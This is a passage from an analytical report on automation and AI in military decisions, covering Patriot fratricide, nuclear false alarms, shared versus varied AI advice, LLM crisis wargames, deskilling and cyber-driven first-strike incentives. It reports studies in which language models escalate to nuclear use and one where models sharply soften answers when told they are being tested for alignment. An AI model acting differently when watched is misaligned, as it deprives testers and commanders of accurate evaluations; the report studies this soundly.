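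Patriot crews saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A missile icon does not show how strong the evidence for a missile is. The main independent evidence should have come from transponders, but the coded system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. According to The Register (2004), the British government linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of that system and to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. Other units' radars also gave little help because the links between air-defence systems were weak and a battery could be largely on its own.

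The crews also had to distinguish nine ballistic missiles from about 41,000 friendly flights in 30 days. Even software that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would make about four such mistakes. Nearly a third of the tracks it labelled as missiles would then be friendly aircraft. In practice, the crews engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft.

Theodore Postol, a physicist and a critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that crews never had a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. This is a good rule, but it wouldn't have been enough to save the two aircraft, because the system had labelled them as missiles. The crews would also have needed to ask whether the label fitted what else they knew. They may have been out of practice at this. According to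 an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It wanted more operator control, a repaired identification system, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The crews did roughly what the Army had trained them to do, so a commander could have predicted their behaviour quite well, but the pilots they were defending could not have predicted that they would become targets.

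### Why people check a reliable machine less

Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and it probably hit every one. A crew that knew this record would have had good reason to trust the system. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) treats experience with Patriot as a guide for newer systems that pair people with machines. Checks on any reliable machine rarely find errors, so operators with other work to do sensibly spend their attention elsewhere.

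People also miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task like screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. An operator looking for a reliable machine's rare mistakes has a similar task.

People may miss an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant, even if it isn't especially accurate. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers worked at a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they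 caught failures efficiently whatever the reliability. That suggests people miss failures because their attention is divided, as the Vincennes crew's was. Fear might have made the volunteers more careful, though, if they had been defending a ship.

An officer should also trust alarms from a more reliable system more. If the peacetime system in the earlier example gave a false alarm on one day in a million instead of one in 10,000, an alarm would be real about 91% of the time, up from 9%. False alarms would be far rarer but much more convincing. That is fine if the one-in-a-million figure is right, but the figure depends on which failures the designers thought of. An estimate based only on how satellites and radars behave would have left out both the test data that caused the 1979 false alarm and the faulty chip that caused those of 1980.

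As in the Maven example, a better machine can be worth having even if people check it less, but the operator will be less prepared for the errors that remain. NORAD's officers got practice at judging alarms about twice a week because their sensors picked up so many things other than attacks. If a system raised an alarm once in ten years, the officer on duty would probably never have seen one before.

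Frequent alarms are an unreliable form of training, because people can get used to dismissing them. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, worried about this complacency in 1979. Commanders could instead feed their crews simulated attacks at a realistic rate, but doing so on the live system would risk another false alarm like the one that November. They need a separate system for these simulations, like the one NORAD had been unable to afford.

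### Confirmation by independent sensors

One remedy is to require a second sensor, preferably of a different kind. NORAD's satellites detected heat and its radars detected solid objects, so sunlight on clouds might cause a false alarm from a satellite but not from a radar. The table gives the chance that an attack is real if both sensors detect 99% of attacks, give false alarms one time in 10,000, and err independently.

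| Chance of attack before the alarm | One sensor reports an attack | A second sensor agrees | The second sensor sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | Over 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

In peacetime, a second sensor settles if a warning is real, whether it detects an attack or not. In a crisis, leaders who put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 before the warning would still think an attack as likely as not after the second sensor detected nothing. A rule against firing without confirmation would hold them back even if their own estimate did not.

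The value of a second sensor depends on the two sensors making their mistakes independently. If one false alarm in ten comes from something that affects both, the chance that an attack is real when both report one in peacetime drops from 99.9% to about 50%. In November 1979, three headquarters saw the same attack on their screens because all three were receiving the same simulated data. Agreement between the screens was therefore not evidence of an attack, and only the sensors could provide a real check. In June 1980 this check worked well because the fault was in NORAD's messages, and SAC and the Pentagon could look at sensor data that did not come from those messages.

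Even so, SAC's controller had acted before comparing the direct data with NORAD's. After June, SAC changed its instructions so that under most conditions the duty officer would make this comparison before alerting the bombers. NORAD also gave its staff a display of their outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. These changes addressed known faults, but GAO (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980, though without setting off alerts.

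Confirmation also takes time. Radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites did, a delay that is tolerable when the flight lasts 30 minutes but much less so when a submarine launches from close to the coast. A government that requires detection by both sensors will miss slightly more real attacks, about 2% instead of 1% in the example. An enemy might also destroy or jam a radar before attacking, in which case the lack of a radar detection would be a sign of attack. A warning crew therefore has to know whether the second sensor is working and detecting nothing, or not working at all.

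Air defence crews have even less time, but the Vincennes and Patriot cases do not show that confirmation was impossible. The Sides had a correct picture of the airliner, and the Vincennes' own consoles showed the correct altitude, which the adviser could have checked at a glance. The Patriot crews had a harder problem, since their battery was poorly connected and an aircraft's failure to answer a query was weak evidence that it was hostile. If 5% of friendly aircraft failed to answer, this would happen on more than 2,000 of 41,000 flights. Safe corridors help because an aircraft's position gives the crew some evidence that does not depend on its transponder.

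Armed forces can gain time by taking reversible steps while they wait for confirmation of an attack. SAC's crews started their engines and then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, since many more decisions were needed before a bomber would be sent to attack. Blair was less comfortable because American war plans by then included an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way, which he thought weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

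Reversible precautions may still frighten an opponent who sees them without knowing their cause. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger", and American officials replied that his complaint was inaccurate and unacceptable. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers who saw American forces going on alert might alert their own and set off a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

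## Variable advice and shared errors in AI systems

The false attack warning of November 1979 appeared at three American headquarters at once because they shared a source. If many staffs consult the same AI model, one mistake could likewise mislead all of them at the same time. But language models can also give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. Following AI advice could therefore make military conduct more uniform or more erratic.

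### Where the variation comes from

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Let A be the action a team takes, expressed as a number, and M the machine's output. The law of total variance is

Var(A) = E[Var(A|M)] + Var(E[A|M]),

where E means "the average of" and the bar means "given". The term E[Var(A|M)] is the variation that remains among people who have seen the same output, averaged over all the outputs the machine gives. This is the human part. The machine part, Var(E[A|M]), is how much people's average action shifts when the output changes.

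Suppose officers have to fire (1) or hold fire (0) at a certain kind of ambiguous track, and without a machine they fire 5% of the time. The variance of their decisions is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. They then get a machine that recommends firing at half of these tracks, and they follow its advice 95% of the time. The officers' departures from the advice still contribute about 0.05, but the variation in the advice adds 0.20, so the total is 0.25, about five times what it was. Only an observer who can't see the recommendations faces this increase. If the machine always recommended holding fire and the officers complied 99% of the time, the variance would fall to about 0.01.

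Reliance can therefore shrink the human part while leaving or enlarging the machine part.

### Twenty teams and one model

Suppose twenty teams each judge whether a ship is carrying weapons, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two teams are wrong on average, with a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. If they all follow one model that is wrong 10% of the time, the average is still two, but all twenty teams are wrong one time in ten and none are wrong the rest of the time. The variance is then 20² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36. In the formula, the human part has dropped from 1.8 to zero and the machine part has risen from zero to 36.

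This happens even if the teams don't always follow the model. If they accept 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, as the operator in the earlier example did, the variance is still about 16. When the model is wrong, 14 of the 20 teams are wrong on average.

Whether shared mistakes are worse than independent ones depends on how the harm grows with the number of mistakes. With independent mistakes, at least one team is wrong 88% of the time, compared with 10% if they all follow the model. If a single wrongful boarding were enough to start a war, the shared model would be much safer. It is more dangerous if the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. A government can apologise for boarding two ships by mistake, but boarding twenty on one day would look like a blockade. The few cases in this report favour the second possibility, since the pursuit of the Yinhe and the shooting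 down of Flight 655 were isolated mistakes and neither led to a wider war. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice, because no neighbouring team reaches a different answer.

All of this assumes that the model gives every team the same answer, which language models often fail to do.

### The wargames of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each game, the same language model made the decisions for all eight countries. Each turn, a country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and ran each combination of model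 and scenario ten times.

All five models escalated at first, even in games that began without an incident. In those games, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (the paper mistakenly gives 256%). In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2% of the actions chosen by the four models with safety training, but about 7% of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without it.

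One country's chance decision changes the situation facing the other seven, so a small difference on the second day can become a large one by the tenth. The differences between games therefore don't show how much a single piece of advice varies. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured that variation directly in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked five models to advise an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan, and let them answer in their own words. They put the same question to each model 20 times and compared every pair of answers, using a score that is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms gave a score of 0.08 on average and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed.

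All five models gave answers that differed in meaning by this standard. One answer from GPT-4 advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. Another advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences, and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia. The two answers scored 0.73, though both also recommended diplomacy and neither recommended an attack. The score measures how different two plans are, not how aggressive they are, so it can't show that the models alternated between recommending peace and recommending war.

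Some of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Even at a temperature of zero, rewording the question without changing its meaning produced noticeably different advice. Two staffs could therefore get different recommendations because their officers worded the same question differently. The models were more consistent when asked to respond to a specific incident than when asked about the crisis in general, probably because the incident had fewer sensible responses.

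*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the same crisis to compare models with people. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and three models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models were no closer to human choices by this count. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to let an AI weapon operate fully automatically, while the other two tended to use the weapon only for targeting. When the researchers added the president's priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions, it became more likely to fire, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

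Members of the simulated teams also disagreed much less than people do. They rarely argued, even when instructed to, and Lamparth and colleagues called this "farcical harmony". Describing all the members as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no detectable difference to the decisions. A staff that rehearsed a crisis with such a simulation would underestimate how much real officers vary.

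### Newer models in nuclear crises

Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on Payne's scale. There were 21 games and 329 turns.

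At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule simulating accidents sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one.

The game's rules probably explain part of this. Whichever side took the more escalatory action in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Conceding was therefore usually a losing move, which it isn't always in a real crisis. The 95% figure is poor evidence of how often these models would advise nuclear use when both sides could gain from stopping.

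In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. Its median peak was 175 on the scale, and it had no wins and four losses. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it had six wins and two losses. The models forecast one another fairly well without deadlines, missing by between 85 and 149 points on average, but some of their forecasts failed badly when time was running out. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

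An observer who had learned how GPT-5.2 behaved in long games would have confidently mispredicted its behavior in short ones. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data by asking models single questions instead of having them play games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

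In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when advising North Korea. Only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer all five times, and only 67% got the same answer at least four times. If models gave their usual answer about 84% of the time on every prompt, the first figure would still be roughly 43%, but the second would be about 83%. The answers must therefore have been very consistent on some prompts and badly divided on others. The team also reshuffled the options each time, so some of the disagreement may come from models favouring an option because of its place in the list.

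An average consistency score would hide this unevenness from a commander, who needs to know whether the model answers the question at hand consistently. Asking the model the same question several times is a simple way to find out.

### What the games can show about people who take advice

In Rivera's and Payne's games, the models made the decisions themselves. Lamparth's experts and models played separately, so no expert received a model's advice. This is a serious limitation, because a person can question a recommendation, consult someone else or ignore it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to see things from the opponent's side or slow matters down, and that the speed and lack of emotion people praise in AI may be weaknesses there. Human leaders advised by a model could still consider the opponent's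 view or delay a decision.

People can also dampen a machine's swings. Suppose that a team chooses how strongly to respond, on a scale from 0 to 10, by mixing its own judgement H with the machine's recommendation M, and gives the machine a weight of r. If the two vary independently,

Var(A) = (1 − r)² × Var(H) + r² × Var(M).

Suppose a team gives equal weight to its own judgment and a machine's advice, and the two vary independently. If each has a variance of 1, the variance of the response is 0.5, so the machine makes the team steadier. If the machine's variance is 4, the variance of the response is 1.25, so the advice makes the team more erratic. Advice that varies somewhat can therefore still steady people who don't follow it completely. This applies only to responses that come in degrees, not to choices such as whether to fire a missile.

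Inconsistent advice is more dangerous if people go looking for the answer they want. Suppose a model recommends a strike 10% of the time when asked about a certain crisis. An officer who already favours a strike and asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer in favour. If the officer shows colleagues only that answer, the officer's view gains authority from a model that usually does not recommend a strike.

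The experiments on aircraft identification and Israeli targeting gave people a machine's advice, and neither found that people simply obeyed it. But participants judged a single aircraft or target and did not face an opponent who would respond. Rivera and colleagues cite research by John Emery that associated heavier use of computers in RAND wargames of the 1950s with more use of nuclear weapons. This evidence is only suggestive, because those computers could not discuss a crisis with a player. Accounts of the research also differ on whether the computers assisted the players or replaced them.

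The games between models become more relevant as people rely more on the advice. Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers with more information than they can absorb may carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. The officers in the queue example had strong reasons to do this. A direct test would randomly assign teams of officers to play a simulated crisis with no adviser, with a model that gives every team the same answer, or with a model that generates a new answer for each team. Comparing the teams' decisions would show how much of the model's variability, and how many of its errors, carry over into the final choice.

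### Testing a model for consistency

A tester can easily check a model's consistency by repeating a question, reordering the options, rewording the text and counting how often the advice changes. The results help show what kind of mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is wrong 10% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a staff that asks five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the model is always wrong about the same 10% of situations, asking again produces the same mistake.

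Making advice more consistent can also turn separate mistakes into shared ones. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. If twenty teams each ask it once, two will get a wrong answer on average, with a variance of 1.8. If a headquarters that wants everyone to act alike asks once and sends the answer to all twenty, the average is still two, but the variance rises to 36 because either every team gets a wrong answer or none does. The headquarters should at least ask several times before sending out an answer.

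A model that recommended a nuclear strike every time would pass such a test, so passing does not show that a model's advice is sound. Short tests also miss rare answers. In the escalation scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons 1.9% of the time. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a certain answer to a question, asking five times will reveal it only about 10% of the time. A tester would need to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

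A larger problem is that models may behave differently when tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 recent models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 situations that varied in features such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's average fell.

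The sentence also changed which factor influenced the ratings most. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models when the sentence was absent, but civilian victims mattered most for 12 when it was included. This was mainly because success and public support lost influence, as the influence of civilian victims did not increase in every model.

A model could therefore seem restrained and consistent to a tester who mentioned the purpose of the test, but not to officers using it in a crisis. Few real testers would state their purpose so bluntly, and Chupilkin did not measure whether models react to subtler signs of a test. But the experiment is reason enough to disguise test questions as ordinary staff work, and Payne's results are a reason to include deadlines. Testers would also have to repeat these tests for each new model within the 30 days that Hegseth allows.

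### Using different models

Another remedy is to consult several models and compare their answers. As with a second sensor, the value of this depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose three models each choose between two answers, each model is wrong 10% of the time, and a staff follows the majority.

| Share of each model's mistakes common to all three | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
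|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the models share half their mistakes, the vote still prevents many errors, but a unanimous answer is wrong about 50 times as often as it would be with independent models.

Buying models from different companies does not guarantee independent advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models from six makers advise a fictional country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would win the game without risk of retaliation, and the instructions said the country's leaders expected to win. In one scenario, the country was already certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, all from different makers, launched in all 30 of their English-language runs, while three Claude models from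 a single maker launched in 0%, 7% and 40% of theirs.

A staff that consulted the first four models would have heard the same recommendation from each, while a staff that used only one maker's models would have heard some disagreement. The agreement shows that models from different companies can respond to the same flawed question in the same way. It may not show a shared mistake, since launching was the surest way to win under the rules and the instructions did not mention human suffering. All 20 models that Chupilkin tested, from 13 makers, also shifted in the same direction when told about the test.

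The language of the question can also change the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its English runs in that scenario and in none of its Japanese ones. In a separate test, telling it to reason in Japanese about an English question cut launches from 93% to 37%. American and Japanese staffs using the same model in their own languages could therefore get different advice in a crisis and might not realise why they were acting differently.

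A force could also divide its teams among several models. If four models make independent mistakes and each advises five of twenty teams, the variance in the number of teams that are wrong falls from 36 to 9, and all twenty are wrong together only one time in 10,000. But the chance that at least one group is wrong rises from 10% to 34%, and a commander has to predict how teams with four different advisers will behave. Because models differ so much in how readily they recommend nuclear threats, neighbouring headquarters could respond very differently to the same event. Using different models would not help if they all read the same outdated database or copies of one false report.

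People who work without the model are another source of independent judgement. Suppose that 18 of the 20 teams follow one model and two work without it, and that the model and each unaided team are wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. When both unaided teams disagree with the model, the model is wrong 90% of the time. When only one disagrees, the model is wrong 10% of the time, because the other team's agreement cancels out the disagreement. A commander could learn a lot from two dissenting teams, even though they are outnumbered nine to one. Their dissent would be less informative if the same misleading evidence fooled everyone, and it wouldn't help at all if the unaided teams had forgotten how to do the job without the model.

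## Loss of skill, loss of systems and the incentive to strike first

Teams that work without a machine can catch its mistakes only while they still know how to do the work. People usually lose that knowledge gradually, without anyone planning it. As the machine takes over the routine cases, people get less practice and are left with only the cases it can't handle.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this loss of skill in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes a few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do the job may have become a novice again, and will struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators take over when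 something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

People who take over from a machine also lack a picture of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time and must act on very little information. An air-defence officer whose display fails during an attack might still know how to identify an aircraft, but not which of the thirty nearby had already identified themselves as friendly.

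A unit can also become dependent on a machine through turnover, even if no one forgets a skill. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Armed forces move people around constantly, so they could lose such skills quickly. If a quarter of a unit's members leave each year and their replacements learn to do the job only with the machine, the share who have done it by hand will fall from 100% to 24% after five years and 10% after eight. Eventually, the supervisors whom struggling operators call for help will also have learned the job only with the machine.

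### Skill loss among doctors

The most direct measurements of skill loss after people start using AI come from medicine, but even there they are few. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study.

That study was *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors later carried out without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell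 from 28.4% to 22.4%. The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no control group, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

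A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

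Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps the Polish doctors had got into a habit of looking less carefully that would wear off once the AI was gone for good. If so, a force whose systems keep cutting out under jamming would be like the Polish doctors, and one that lost its systems entirely might recover its skill. That recovery would help little in a war decided in its first three days.

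Searching a screen for a small irregular shape is similar to an image analyst's work. But the doctors still handled the instrument and examined every patient themselves, while the AI only pointed things out. Staff officers who hand over a whole task to a computer, such as matching reports to radar tracks, get no practice at it, so they could lose more skill than the doctors did. The nearest military example is the Patriot officers whose aircraft-tracking skills faded over 12 years, but the Army's decision to train them mainly against ballistic missiles may explain that loss just as well as automation does.

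### Moral skill

Shannon Vallor applies the same reasoning to moral judgement in her work on moral deskilling. Following Aristotle, she argues that people learn moral judgement much as they learn a craft, by making real decisions, seeing the results and correcting themselves. A soldier who has often had to decide whether a man on a roof is a lookout or is repairing an aerial learns what to look for, which he would not learn from only confirming a machine's labels, even if he knew the laws of war well.

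One reasonable objection is that most soldiers get little practice at such decisions anyway, and that combat can coarsen judgement as well as train it. A machine that handled the easy cases might also leave an officer more time for the hard ones, and Vallor accepts that technology can strengthen moral skills if people design and use it for that purpose. Her argument is harder to test than a claim about colonoscopy, because a laboratory can confirm an adenoma, but there is no comparable test of whether a decision to hold fire was right. If she is right, officers would become more predictable in routine cases but less reliable at noticing that an order made no sense.

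### When a system fails or nobody trusts it

A unit that loses a system can wait for it to come back, do the work by hand, or act on whatever information it still has. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) gives the example of the US Air Force centres that process intelligence from aircraft almost as soon as it arrives. Without links to these centres, aircraft would have to land and upload their data through equipment poorly suited to the job. Commanders would receive intelligence late or have only raw data from nearby aircraft. They could wait for the aircraft to land, or strike using the last intelligence they had.

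A staff working by hand also has to leave most of its work undone. If it can process 100 reports an hour with its software and 15 without it, somebody has to choose which 85 to ignore, and two staffs may choose differently. Their superiors would not know which reports had gone unread.

All of this assumes that people notice the failure. In 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syrian airspace and the air defences did not react. Schneider cites later reports that the Israelis may have shut the defences down with a cyberattack. If so, a crew whose screen was blank but seemed to be working would have had no reason to switch to a backup. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond anyone's control.

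Better equipment can make deception harder to detect. According to Schneider, a digital upgrade raises the advertised chance of a kill with one Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile from 50% with analogue equipment to between 72% and 99%. The upgraded radar is also easier to operate, so technicians need less training and may lose the ability to recognise false data and override it by hand.

Distrust of a system can do as much damage as its failure. Schneider's opinion piece *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* warns that inexperienced users may either believe everything an AI tells them or believe nothing, which would leave a force unable to respond. Suppose an intruder has altered one of a headquarters' 20 data feeds and nobody knows which. Any one feed is still 95% likely to be sound. A staff that switches off all 20 loses 19 good ones, and an enemy might cause the same shutdown merely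 by claiming to have broken in. The staff would be wiser to keep using the feeds for steps it can reverse, such as sending a reconnaissance aircraft, and to require another source before firing.

Interference can also cause escalation that the attacker did not want. CSET warns that tampering with an opponent's AI could set off unforeseen failures. A state that corrupts a warning system's data to hide its aircraft might instead make the system report missiles. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a more recent article by Schneider, argues that attacks exploiting people's trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. She also discusses the danger of conventional and nuclear forces sharing networks. A state that tried to blind an opponent's air defences could also cut its nuclear communications, which the opponent could take as preparation for a nuclear attack.

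An attacker has a strong reason to keep quiet about a successful break-in, because the victim would otherwise repair the damage. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* lists this incentive to misrepresent the balance of power among the risks of hacking nuclear command systems. In a crisis, both sides may then stand firm, because the victim believes its weapons work and the attacker knows they don't.

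### Why a good peacetime record says little

Suppose two units each make the right decision 95% of the time with their software, but without it unit A is right 80% of the time and unit B 50%.

| Share of days without the software | Unit A is right | Unit B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (peacetime) | 94.85% | 94.55% |
| 50% (war) | 87.5% | 72.5% |

A commander would need to see thousands of peacetime decisions to tell the units apart, even though the gap between them in the war is 15 percentage points.

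Peacetime failures are also less severe than those an enemy would cause. Technicians often announce them in advance, neighbouring units still have working systems, and staff can usually stop work until their own system returns, so they practise waiting. An enemy would choose the worst moment, disable several units' systems at once and try to hide that it had done so. A superior who has only seen staff wait out a software update has little basis for predicting whether they would wait during an attack, and an opponent has even less.

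### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Schneider writes about whole armed forces becoming dependent on their networks. In 2016 she thought that few states, if any, were completely dependent, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China were pursuing capabilities that could make them so. Her capability/vulnerability paradox is that the networks that make a force powerful also give its opponents a reason to strike first. A weaker state may think it can win only by crippling those networks at the start of a war. The stronger state knows this, so it also has a reason to strike first, to destroy the weaker state's means of attacking the networks, even though it would easily win if they kept working.

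She compares this to dependence on oil. Engines made armies and navies far more effective but left them needing fuel, and the American oil embargo was a major factor in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

Under the L1/L2 rule, the paradox can lower both sides' thresholds for striking first. In the earlier example, a side would lose 60 by striking first (L1) and 100 by being struck first (L2), so its threshold was 60%. If an enemy's first strike would now disable the networks that side depends on, its L2 might double to 200, which would lower its threshold to 30%. Its opponent would face a much weaker reply after striking first. If the opponent's L1 falls from 60 to 30 as a result and its L2 stays at 100, its threshold is also 30%. Two governments that each put the chance of attack at 40% would have waited when their thresholds were 60%, but would both strike with thresholds of 30%.

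But this calculation assumes that the dependent side can save its networks by striking first. Missiles aimed at its satellites might be open to attack, but hackers in an ordinary office block are hard to find, and their code may already be in place. In the example, losing the networks costs the dependent side 100. If the opponent could still disable them after being hit, that cost belongs in L1 as well:

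| Chance that the networks fail even if the dependent side strikes first | L1 | L2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| 50% | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| 100% | 160 | 200 | 80% |

Once that chance exceeds 60%, dependence makes the side more reluctant to strike than it was before it had the networks. So the paradox gives the dependent state a reason to attack only if attacking can remove its vulnerability. The weaker state's temptation to attack does not have this limit, so it is the more worrying half of the paradox.

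### What could hold an attacker back

The weaker state still can't be sure its attack would work. Suppose its L1 is 30 if a cyberattack disables the other side's networks, but 90 if the attack fails and it faces an intact and provoked opponent. With an even chance of success, L1 averages 60 and the threshold returns to 60%. But this uncertainty restrains leaders only if they recognise it. If they wrongly believe the attack has a 90% chance of success, they will use an L1 of 36 and may strike at 36%.

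Redundancy can make an attack on a network less likely to succeed. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, explains that a network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but can collapse after one or two well-chosen attacks. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them keeps working after losing some of them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of cutting each of four independent routes, the chance of cutting all four is about 6%. If all four run the same flawed software, that chance could be close to 50%. Redundant networks are also slower, more expensive and harder to understand. Schneider expects this complexity to raise the risk of accidents even as it lowers the temptation to attack.

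Nuclear weapons are a much stronger restraint, as long as they would survive an attack. Suppose any war between the two states carries a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation, in which each would lose 10,000. This adds 1,000 to every loss in the example. The dependent side's threshold rises from 30% to 88% (1,060/1,200), and its opponent's from 30% to 94% (1,030/1,100). But if the opponent thinks a cyberattack could prevent retaliation, its L1 no longer includes the extra 1,000, and its threshold falls to about 3% (30/1,100). Hacking a nuclear command network is therefore far more dangerous than hacking the networks that conventional forces use.

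### The "Hacking Nuclear Stability" wargames

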